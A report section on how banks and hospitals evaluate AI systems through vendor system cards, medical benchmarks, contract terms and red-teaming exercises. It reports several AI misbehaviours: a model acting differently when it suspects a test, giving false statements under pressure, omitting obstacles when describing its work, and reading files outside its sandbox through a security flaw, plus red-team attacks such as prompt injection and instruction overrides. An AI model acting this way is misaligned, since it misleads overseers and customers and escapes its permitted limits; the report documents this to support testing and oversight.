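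Fit with the record system seems to matter elsewhere too. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed several vendors, focusing on products that worked within its Epic system, and then piloted only one, Nuance's DAX. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* describes a 2025 survey of 233 health systems in which 80% said that existing vendors and their partners had a significant advantage over newcomers, and 70% were more comfortable sharing data with them.

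Some clinicians thought their hospitals had decided too quickly. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of clinicians' online accounts, one described a trial of three products, and others complained that the trial period was too short to assess the tools properly. Another recalled discussions that centred on price, quality, usability and compliance. None of the quoted clinicians mentions a public ranking of models. Quotations from a few people can't show how common these experiences are, and people with complaints are more likely to post.

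### Customer ratings and medical benchmarks

KLAS is the closest thing to a leaderboard in these purchases. Its ratings come from customers who have used the product, so they cover installation and support as well as the underlying model, while a benchmark covers only the model. In this respect, they are more relevant to a hospital than Arena's votes. But a satisfied customer may not know how often a note omits a drug allergy, and early customers may differ from the next buyer.

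McLeod's account mentions the KLAS and AVIA listings but not the vendors' scores. McLeod's staff may have used the listings as a directory of companies to call, in which case a low-rated vendor could have reached the trial as easily as a high-rated one. The staff trusted both services to be unbiased. Hospitals have few alternatives because, as *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* points out, vendors' technical claims are hard to compare across products.

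MedHELM, Stanford's set of medical tests, is meant to rank models for hospital work. The 2026 paper *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* describes 37 benchmarks that cover 22 kinds of task, from planning treatment to scheduling staff. Twenty-nine clinicians helped check and expand the list of tasks. The nine models in the paper did best at writing notes and communicating with patients and worst at administration, where they averaged between 0.53 and 0.63 out of 1. A hospital that wants help with billing codes would learn more from a model's administration score than from its overall rank.

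The paper also compares MedHELM with general rankings, including Arena's. GPT-4o was at the 80th percentile on the general rankings but the 56th on MedHELM, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was at the 86th but the 44th. The researchers conclude that general scores cannot reliably predict medical performance. Bean and colleagues' study of patients using chatbots supports a similar conclusion about exam scores. However, the percentiles are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion because they depend on which other models are ranked. MedHELM ranked nine models, and GPT-4o's fifth place put it at the 56th percentile. If the general rankings included many weaker models, as Arena's does, both models would have had a higher percentile there even if they were just as good at medical tasks as at general ones.

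The researchers used a panel of three language models to score free-text answers, and 20 clinicians rated a sample of the same answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the panel's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. If doctors disagree this much about what makes a good note, a hospital that asks only one or two of them to grade a vendor's product will get a result that depends heavily on whom it asked, which is why McLeod's panel of 25 was a sensible precaution.

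There appears to be no published case of a hospital buying a model or product because of its MedHELM results. The MedHELM paper presents this as something MedHELM "could enable". The closest link is that the technology team at Stanford Health Care, which runs hospitals, helped build MedHELM, according to Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*. That team could easily have used the results in its own choices without publishing the fact.

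MedHELM ranks models, but most hospitals buy finished products, so the ranking is more useful to the 29% of generative AI users that develop some of their own tools. They can also run MedHELM's software to create a local leaderboard, as Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* explains. Vendors of note-writing tools could do the same.

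## What can a buyer learn from a vendor's own tests?

A vendor's tests can reveal faults in a model that no customer would find, but they can't show how well a firm's own AI system will work. Vendors also choose what to publish, and most large AI companies disclose less than half of what researchers look for. A firm can ask for more in its contract, although US bank trade groups report that banks often lack the bargaining power to get it.

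### What vendors supply

The most detailed public document is usually the system card, a report on tests and safeguards that an AI company publishes with a new model. A clinical tool may come with a model card, which is much shorter and typically states the tool's purpose, its accuracy and which patients' data the vendor used. An accuracy figure is of little use to a hospital unless it knows which patients the vendor counted as having the condition, as the Epic sepsis model showed.

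Buyers also get evidence from vendors privately. A bank's risk staff send the vendor a questionnaire about its finances, legal compliance, information security and handling of incidents. The vendor answers it and sends security certificates and auditors' reports. These documents rarely include the model's error rate, so a buyer may also ask for test results. If the vendor shares those in confidence, the buyer may not be free to show them to an outside expert.

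### One system card, read by a bank and a hospital

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale and has filters that block some requests about biology and hacking. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted organisations can use it directly.

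The table lists the tests that would be most useful to a bank or hospital.

| Test | What a buyer can learn | What the buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads) | How well the model resists known attacks | Whether an instruction hidden in a complaint would work on the bank's assistant |
| Factual questions | How often the model guesses instead of admitting it doesn't know | How often a summary omits a customer's debts |
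| Long professional documents | Whether the model can find and use details in them | Whether it can do so with the bank's emails and call transcripts |
| Health questions | How good the answers are by the test's criteria | Whether a clinical note omits a drug allergy |
| Bias in answering questions | Whether stereotypes affect the answers | Whether summaries are worse for some groups of customers |
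| Other languages | How much performance drops outside English | Whether the model understands the insurer's own customers |

Much of the card would be of little use to either buyer. Anthropic spends 31 pages on catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical weapons, and 27 on the model's own apparent welfare, but about two on healthcare. Anthropic also writes the card for regulators and the public, but a hospital committee that receives 200 pages of tests could easily overestimate how many of those tests concern patients.

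Some of the findings would help a bank design its own tests. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, and more often follows instructions to say something false if it judges the harm to be low. A bank writes the standing instructions for its assistant, so it should check them for anything that could encourage false answers. The model is also somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This matters much more for an assistant that talks to customers than for one that only summarises complaints.

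OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health, prompt injection and false statements. In November, OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A bank that read this might test whether its assistant reports that it couldn't open an attachment.

So vendors do publish unflattering results, and a buyer who skips the card because it comes from the seller will miss useful warnings.

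### Where the evidence stops

Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, the version that most firms can't buy. When Anthropic tested the model on the company's own website, written safety instructions helped the model handle harmful requests better. A bank's assistant would have different instructions, which might make the model safer or less safe than in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has the same limitation, because the company tested the model's behavior as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds to the product.

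Safeguards also affect how useful a model is. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports independent tests in which older Claude models answered when Fable refused. Counting those answers as failures lowered the score on a legal research test only from 55.3% to 54.3%. On SRE Bench, which tests how well models keep computer systems running, an older model had helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and the same recount lowered the score from 22.9% to 10.7%. A bank might therefore notice the safeguards in its technology department, though probably never in its complaints department.

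The vendor also chooses the comparisons. Anthropic's figures for competitors' models come mostly from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards. A buyer who finds that such a figure matches a leaderboard may therefore be looking at the same result twice.

Another difficulty is that models can recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the published results are too favourable, and a buyer can't tell by how much.

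Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A bank that began a ten-week validation of Fable 5.1 on the day that model was released would have finished the day after Fable 5.2 came out. OpenAI updated two cheaper models even sooner. It launched them in September (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*) and had published a card for an update to both (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026) by 7 October.

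### How much developers disclose

A buyer can't tell from one company's card how much disclosure is normal, but can compare companies using the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on 100 yes-or-no items about what they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

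Part of the fall may come from the scoring. Wan and colleagues changed many of the items, added companies, and collected the information themselves for six companies that didn't submit a report. But some companies did stop disclosing certain information.

Most companies publish plenty of test results, but according to Wan and colleagues, they give too little detail for outsiders to understand the methods or repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so a buyer can't rule out that a high score partly reflects memorised questions.

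Companies that sell mainly to businesses took the top three places, which suggests that buyers can get more information when a vendor depends on them. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which led among established financial institutions in the Cambridge survey, all belong to a middle group that averaged 36. Banks evidently buy from companies with mediocre disclosure, perhaps because they prefer those companies' models or because they get more information privately.

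*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares developers' reports with tests by outsiders on seven kinds of social impact. Each kind was missing from between 50% and 92% of the 186 developer reports. Outsiders fill some of these gaps, providing 1,388 of the 1,670 entries in the data for one kind of impact, but they provide none for the kind that developers left out most often. A buyer can look up outside tests for the first kind but can only ask the vendor about the second.

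### What a contract can secure

Audit rights are one of four contract terms that would help the bank with the complaints assistant. They let the bank, or someone it hires, inspect the vendor's records and controls. This is useful for checking whether the vendor deletes customer data as promised, but less useful for finding bad summaries, which the bank can do better by reading the summaries.

Notice of changes matters more, because the bank needs ten weeks to validate a new model. It could finish before the model arrives if it had 90 days' notice, but 30 days would leave it almost six weeks short.

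A fixed version goes further, because the vendor promises to keep supplying the model the bank tested until an agreed date. The promise should also cover the vendor's filters. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that it was still working to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. That is welcome, but the same model may answer a question in December that it refused in September.

The fourth term is access for testing, ideally to each new version before it replaces the old one. Data terms can limit this testing. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that users of Claude Fable 5, an earlier version, had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the answers for 30 days, and that some outside testers withheld their private questions for this reason. A hospital that couldn't accept such a term would have to test on invented patient records.

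### Bargaining power

The fullest recent account of whether firms can get these terms is the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), which the association published in May with three other US trade groups, including one for community banks. It draws on conversations with members and a private discussion among banks, technology companies and current and former supervisors. JPMorgan Chase, Capital One and Anthropic took part.

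The trade groups report that banks often can't get the information, audit rights or contractual protections they want from dominant vendors. Large vendors may withhold test results, performance data and details of how they developed a product. The problem affects banks of every size but is worse for small and mid-sized ones. New technology companies can also be frustrating to deal with, though often because they don't know what a bank is required to ask.

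Banks have some leverage when they can point to a supervisor's written expectations for outside suppliers. Several participants therefore didn't want US supervisors to shorten their guidance, even though banks often complain about detailed rules.

According to the trade groups, banks can't credibly threaten to leave the few companies that provide cloud computing and leading AI models. This seems truer of cloud computing than of AI models, since many banks already use more than one model supplier. But threatening to leave achieves little if no supplier will share its test results.

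The paper doesn't count refused requests, and the trade groups that published it have an interest in the outcome because they want supervisors not to criticise banks for lacking information that vendors won't provide. That is fair to a community bank with no influence over Google, but it could also weaken one of the bank's few arguments for getting the information. The groups partly address this by proposing that banks report uncooperative vendors to supervisors, who could then examine those vendors directly.

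They also want banks to rely less on pre-launch paperwork and more on monitoring and "circuit breakers", meaning ways to detect a failure, isolate the system and switch to another supplier or to manual work. For the complaints assistant, switching to manual work is easy as long as the bank still employs enough handlers to read the complaints.

Hospitals may be in a weaker bargaining position than banks when the AI comes from the supplier of their patient record software. The supplier knows that replacing the software that holds every patient's chart is a huge project, much harder than replacing one AI model.

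### The case for relying on vendors

A small bank may have good reason to rely on its vendor. Anthropic, for example, can examine a model's training data and internal workings, test versions without safety training and watch how its own staff use the model, and no customer can do all of this.

Vendors also see far more use of a model than a buyer does, so they can catch rarer faults. Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Suppose the complaints assistant had a fault that appeared once in 10,000 summaries. The bank's test on 300 old complaints would have a 3% chance of including at least one example. To have a 95% chance, the bank would need about 30,000 summaries, which would take 15 months at 2,000 complaints a month.

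Shared evidence also saves work. More than 4,000 US banking organisations must manage the risks of outside suppliers. If each spent two days checking the same vendor's security documents, the total would be more than 30 years of one person's work. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners propose a "common app", a standard set of questions that a vendor would answer once for everyone. Banks could then spend their time on questions that depend on their own use of the product.

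This division of labour is sensible, provided that banks do the local test. The vendor is better placed to find out whether a model resists known attacks or behaves oddly once in 10,000 times, but only the bank has its own complaints, instructions and handlers. A standard form could make it easier to skip the local test, because the file would look complete. If the vendor had missed a fault, every bank that relied on the form would miss it too.

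### Will buyers see what outside auditors find?

Outsiders already test some models before release. In one test, Mythos 5.1 used a security flaw to read files outside the area where it was supposed to work. Anthropic publicly reported the incident and rated it as minor. But Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the model's card, and outside testers generally depend on vendors for early access.

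In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

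The auditors will therefore start work before the standards have to be in place, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the findings or show them to customers, so buyers should assume they won't see the results unless a company volunteers them or a contract requires it. That could change, since the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

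The commitment also leaves out many of the companies that regulated firms buy from. The six do not include Microsoft, Amazon or Epic, whose software puts AI into many hospitals.

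## What does a firm's own red-teaming find that a ranking misses?

A firm that red-teams its own AI system can find faults caused by its documents, instructions and filters, as well as outputs that break rules specific to its industry. Public rankings rarely cover these problems, and a vendor's red-teaming can't cover parts that the firm added later. Published exercises in finance and medicine have found many such problems, but there is little evidence on how many regulated firms red-team their own systems.

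### An exercise at the bank

Suppose the complaints assistant has passed its test on 300 old complaints. The customers who wrote them were probably not trying to trick a machine, so the bank now wants to know how the assistant responds when someone does try, or when an honest complaint is unusually awkward.

Red-teaming starts with a list of harms. The head of complaints, a compliance officer and two handlers might write down a dozen and keep the five that would hurt customers most. The assistant could leave a customer's debts out of a summary, reveal another customer's details, obey an instruction hidden in a complaint, tone down an accusation against a member of staff, or write worse summaries for people with poor English. Help with making weapons, which is on most general lists of AI risks, would hardly matter here.

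The bank then chooses testers. Staff who handle complaints know what real ones look like, and security staff know how people attack software. The developers can help, but they are likely to test for problems they have already thought of.

Before testing, the bank writes down a specific definition of failure. For example, a summary fails if a handler who read nothing else would miss a fact that obliges the bank to act. The bank also decides at this stage which results would stop the launch, because people who want the project to go ahead will argue for looser limits once they have seen the results.

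The testers work on a copy of the whole assistant, with its real instructions and filters but invented customers. They repeat each attempt several times and record the version of every component. Two people grade each summary separately, and a third settles disagreements.

A bank can sometimes fix a failure without changing the model. If the assistant reveals other customers' details, the simplest remedy may be to cut off its access to their records. The bank then retests the failed cases, some new variants that the developers haven't seen, and a batch of ordinary complaints. Without the ordinary complaints, the bank might not notice that a new filter stops every leak but also blocks half of the harmless summaries.

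### Financial rules that general filters miss

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe carrying out much of this process at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms. They listed 14 categories of risk for investment and capital markets firms. These include risks that appear on most lists, such as discrimination, and risks that come from financial rules, such as sharing information that could move a share price or recommending a particular investment. The question "Should I buy SPY today?", about a fund that tracks US shares, is harmless in most settings, but answering it could break the rules that a regulated firm must follow.

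Bloomberg held four red-teaming events to test applications that answer financial questions using news and company filings. The testers had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and all received training on the list of risks. They produced 10,400 inputs. Graders judged 5,898 of those inputs unsafe, but only 772 of the 7,340 recorded answers.

Gehrmann and colleagues then used the inputs to test four openly available filters. They ran each filter with its default instructions and again with Bloomberg's categories added. They also ran the filters on 649 ordinary questions that no filter should block.

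| Filter | Unsafe inputs caught, default | Unsafe inputs caught, finance categories added | Ordinary questions flagged, default | Ordinary questions flagged, finance categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

With default settings, even the best filter missed 78% of the unsafe inputs. The extra instructions helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged almost a third of the ordinary questions. At that rate, the bank with 2,000 complaints a month would get about 650 false alarms.

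The filters also did worse on subjects they were supposed to cover. Llama Guard 3's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 on their own test, using a measure that combines precision and recall. On Bloomberg's examples about violence, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, it scored 0.34. The two tests define these subjects somewhat differently, but Gehrmann and colleagues argue that this explains little of the drop.

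These were early filters, and newer ones may do better. Gehrmann and colleagues also left out banks and insurers, whose lists of risks might differ. An insurer's list would probably include wrong statements about what a policy covers.

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) is a newer study that includes banking and insurance. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali used software to attack a range of models over several rounds of conversation. Their score reflects how serious a disclosure is, whereas a simple success rate counts a vague hint and a usable plan for fraud as one failure each. Longer conversations, in which the attacker adapted to the model's answers, led to more failures and more serious ones. Testing one question at a time could therefore make a customer chatbot look safer than it is. This matters less for the complaints assistant,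 which reads a complaint once and doesn't converse with the customer.

### Safe models and safe documents

Many firms use retrieval-augmented generation, which connects a model to a store of documents so that it answers from them rather than from its training data. This usually makes answers more accurate, and it seems reasonable to expect safe answers from a safe model with safe documents.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), another Bloomberg study, tested this on 11 models. It put 5,592 harmful questions to each model, first alone and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the 11 gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it gave them in all 16 risk categories, up from seven.

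The unsafe answers rarely came from harmful documents. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time even when the paragraphs were safe. In one case, a model turned a passage about police putting GPS trackers on cars into advice on escaping the police. Models also added harmful details from memory, although they were instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

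A safety ranking of the models without documents would still have been somewhat useful, because their order stayed mostly the same when documents were added. But it would have hidden a large difference near the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B each gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents. With documents, the rate was about 1% for Claude and about 9% for the two Llama models. Gemma-7B looked safe with documents partly because it was bad at using them, and it refused to answer 22% of a set of harmless questions.

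An and colleagues also found that attacks which worked on a model alone often failed once the model had documents. A firm that copied attack prompts from the internet might think its system was secure when it had only used the wrong attacks.

The study used Wikipedia, while a bank would use its own policies and customer files, and the models it tested are now old. A program from the Llama Guard family graded the answers, so the exact rates depend on how accurately it detected harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measures the safety of models that use retrieved documents, so public tests may soon cover the general problem. A firm would still have to test models with its own documents.

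### Clinicians test a chatbot

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting at Stanford where 80 clinicians, students and technical specialists looked for faults in ChatGPT. Each table had at least one doctor and one computer scientist or engineer. The participants wrote difficult requests that someone might realistically make in medical care. The researchers ran 376 of these prompts on three versions of ChatGPT and later on a fourth, GPT-4o, producing 1,504 responses in total.

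Six medical students graded the responses for danger to patients, breaches of privacy, factual errors and bias. Two students reviewed each response, and a third broke ties. They judged 20.1% of responses inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. Since the participants were trying to write hard prompts, the models would probably fail less often in ordinary use.

The phrasing of a request made a large difference. When asked directly, the models said it was not acceptable to leave a patient's medical information in a public place. But when a doctor asked for a letter giving a patient's brain cancer diagnosis, to be left in the lobby of the patient's office, the model wrote it without a warning. On a benchmark containing only the direct question, the model would get full marks for privacy.

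Participants also sent the same prompt several times, changing only the patient's race. For a patient who had fallen, the plan included pain relief when the patient was white but not when the patient was Black. A hospital that looked at either plan alone might have missed the bias.

GPT-3.5 gave the most inappropriate responses, at 25.8%, compared with 16.5% for GPT-4. But 81 of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled well produced an inappropriate response from a newer version. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because each version answered each prompt only once. A hospital that upgraded because of better overall scores would still have needed to repeat its old tests.

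Chang and colleagues tested general chatbots from 2023 and 2024, not a hospital's own system with its instructions and patient records. Their results are good evidence that clinicians can find faults that matter to patients, but they don't show how often a current hospital system would fail.

### Whole systems in Singapore

The best public account of tests on firms' own systems comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which took place from February to May 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing companies. The AI Verify Foundation, part of Singapore's infocomm and media authority, ran the pilot and required the testers to examine the whole application. The table describes four of the pilot's health and finance cases.

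| Organisation | What the AI system does | Test material | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up | About 100 old reports | About 30 hours |
| Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency | Answers the public's health questions | About 500 benchmark questions and 750 adversarial ones | About four weeks |
| Standard Chartered | Drafts emails to wealth management clients | Invented clients, starting with 20 | About 620 hours |
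| Tookitaki, a software vendor | Helps banks' staff investigate possible money laundering | 400 summaries and 300 queries | About 150 hours |

At the hospital, testers compared eight facts in each summary with experts' answers, then checked the recommendation separately. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the recommendation was sometimes right even though the facts were wrong. A recommendation can rest on several facts, so one error may not change it. A test of the recommendation alone would have passed these cases, but the same error could have sent another patient for a check-up years too late. The testers suggested showing the source text beside each fact so that a doctor could check it quickly. They also found that their computer version of the medical guidelines had missed some unusual cases, so a few apparent failures may have been faults in the test.

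Tookitaki's testers looked for misuse by trusted employees. They wrote requests that broke anti-money-laundering policy, such as requests for another customer's personal data or for tips on closing alerts automatically. They also corrupted some of the input data, because real records contain typing errors and missing values. But the AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) notes that no real client data were available and that the tests ran on the vendor's own computers.

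Standard Chartered's case shows how much work it takes to turn a firm's rules into tests. PwC, the testing company, converted the bank's instructions into a checklist, including a ban on language that promises returns. A language model checked each draft against it, and human experts graded some of the same drafts to verify the model's results. Staff time was the main expense, as the computing cost only a few hundred dollars. The AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) reports that risk reviews and contracts took considerable time before testing could begin. Neither this case nor the hospital's included deliberate attacks.

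According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 13 of the pilot's 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty. Most testers used a few hundred cases. Only five projects used standard benchmarks, mainly for general risks such as offensive content. Testers had little use for benchmarks when checking whether an answer matched a firm's internal documents.

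In *AI Verify Foundation*, one participant, the software vendor Unique, says tests of its investment research assistant showed where answer quality depended on finding the right documents. Unique adjusted the search and the instructions as a result. Switching to a higher-ranked model might have made little difference in such a case.

The pilot offers less evidence about how testing affects the choice of a model. Nearly all the applications were already in use, at least by a small group, so the firms had chosen their models before the testers arrived.

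### How common is red-teaming?

Seven of the 17 projects in the Singapore pilot included red-teaming. The participants were volunteers with an interest in testing, drawn from ten industries, so the share among banks, insurers and hospitals in general may well be lower. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 18% to 67%.

Surveys of regulated firms offer only indirect evidence about red-teaming. About half of the UK financial firms that completed the Bank of England's 2026 survey reported leakage testing, which may include some red-teaming but covers only one kind of harm. The hospital surveys count checks for accuracy and bias, which hospitals can do without trying to make the system fail.

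More firms can now do this kind of testing. The Singapore pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), and its case studies include healthcare and finance. In the UK, the financial regulator runs a programme that looks at whole systems, including their controls and human checks, according to QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA’s live AI testing push in UK*. Both programmes involve small groups of willing firms, so they don't show what other firms do.

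### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the bank runs 300 tests and finds no failures. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. With 300 tests, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The bank can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. When no test fails, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so bringing it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests.

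By the formula above, it takes about 92,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 times. A guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's main report mistakenly puts the number at about 10,000, which gives only a 63% chance of seeing the fault.

The 1% limit also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, but red-team tests usually meet neither condition. If the testers had 30 ideas and wrote ten versions of each, and all ten versions always passed or failed together, the bank would in effect have only 30 tests, and the limit would be about 10%. The tests are also harder than ordinary complaints, so the bank can't use them to estimate the failure rate in everyday use, whether or not the assistant passes them. For that, it needs a random sample of real complaints.

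Testers' choices affect which faults they find. In Bloomberg's exercises, 1,687 of the unsafe inputs were attempts to override the system's instructions, and only ten involved discrimination. The organisers hadn't asked for discriminatory inputs, and participants were reluctant to write them. A report listing few discrimination failures would therefore have mainly reflected how few people had tested for them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) discusses the influence of the instructions testers are given.

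Grading can change the result just as much. If two graders both fail ten of the 300 summaries and disagree about another 30, the failure rate is 3% when both must agree and 13% when one objection is enough. Automated graders may also miss failures. Llama Guard 3 caught only 12% of the unsafe answers in Bloomberg's data. If the bank's grader missed as many, 300 tests with no recorded failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

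Averages can also hide serious failures. Testers scored the answers of Synapxe's health chatbot from 1 to 5, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) warns that a score of 4.9 could still conceal critical risks. If 4.9 were a simple average of 750 answers, 18 of them could have received a 1, the score for fully complying with a dangerous request.

Outsiders usually can't check a firm's red-teaming results. The organisers of the Singapore pilot did not ask to see the test results, and the hospital and Standard Chartered kept theirs confidential. Firms have good reason to keep successful attacks secret until they fix the fault, and testing companies want to protect their methods. But a firm could publish the number of tests, its definition of failure and the number of failures without helping an attacker. Chang and colleagues went further and published all their prompts and graded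 responses, so any hospital can run the same prompts on its own system.

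## Which safety properties get measured, and do buyers' habits decide it?

Public tests measure accuracy far more often than fairness, privacy or consistency. One explanation is that buyers choose models by capability rankings, so developers work on what those rankings measure and neglect the rest. The gap in testing is well documented, but the explanation is doubtful, partly because medical researchers and hospitals also put accuracy first, though they aren't competing on leaderboards.

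### What each kind of test covers

The table compares four kinds of testing on eight properties that matter to a regulated firm. A model has calibrated confidence if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. An agent stays within its permissions if it does only what its users have authorised, even when a forbidden shortcut would be faster.

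| Property | Public capability rankings | Public safety rankings | Vendor tests | In-house tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | Usually, on general tasks | Rarely | Usually, on general tasks | Usually, on the firm's own task |
| Fairness between groups | Rarely | Sometimes, mainly stereotypes | Sometimes, mainly stereotypes | Sometimes |
| Privacy | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
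| Invented facts | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes |
| Consistency | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Resistance to misuse | Rarely | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Calibrated confidence | Sometimes, through credit for declining to answer | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Agents staying within permissions | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Little evidence |

These are rough judgements. The in-house column is the least certain, because surveys of banks and hospitals ask mostly about accuracy, bias and monitoring.

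Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, lists the benchmark results that the makers of seven well-known models published. They published 36 of a possible 63 results on nine capability benchmarks, but five on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible use. The models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers also test these properties internally, but they rarely publish results from a shared set of tests. A buyer can therefore know that two vendors tested for misuse without knowing which model resisted it better.

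Even when a public test exists, it may miss the fault that a buyer cares about. The software company Vectara ranks models by how often they add false information when summarising news articles. The 15 leading models did so in 1.8% to 5.4% of summaries. At those rates, the bank's complaints department would get between 36 and 108 faulty summaries a month. But the rates may not hold for complaint files, which are much longer than news articles. Vectara also counts only additions, so a summary that left out a customer's debts would pass.

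AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, comes closer to measuring calibrated confidence. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law and health, and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. When the 26 models tested didn't give the right answer, they gave a wrong one rather than declining between 22% and 94% of the time, depending on the model.

Customers can also be wrong about what happened to them. KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions, tests whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Newer models got 95% of the questions right when another person held a false belief, but only 62.6% when the user did. It's unclear which figure applies better to complaints, because customers write them in the first person but employees give them to the model.

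Fairness tests mostly look for stereotypes. The best known, BBQ, describes an ambiguous situation and checks whether the model uses a stereotype to explain it. A bank would also want to know whether some customers get worse summaries, and language tests can help with that. On a test of common sense in Slovenian, Mistral Medium 3.1 fell from 90.0% in the standard language to 53.2% in a regional dialect, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. GPT-5 fell from 99.8% to 88.6%.

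### What coverage studies have counted

The best-known count comes from a systematic review in *JAMA*, in which Suhana Bedi and colleagues examined 519 studies of language models in healthcare, published between 2022 and early 2024. Of these studies, 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% measured fairness or bias, and about 1% measured calibration. Only 5% used real patient data.

Those studies are now old, and many simply gave a model exam questions. Hospitals' own tests of predictive models are more balanced, though they still focus more on accuracy than on bias. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) said in September that hospitals and researchers still don't consistently apply standard approaches to evaluating language models.

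Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined which of the EU's concerns about general-purpose AI are tested by benchmarks. The code of practice under the EU AI Act lists 13 capabilities, such as hacking, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias, that developers of the most powerful models should consider. The researchers took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model label each question with the concerns it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement.

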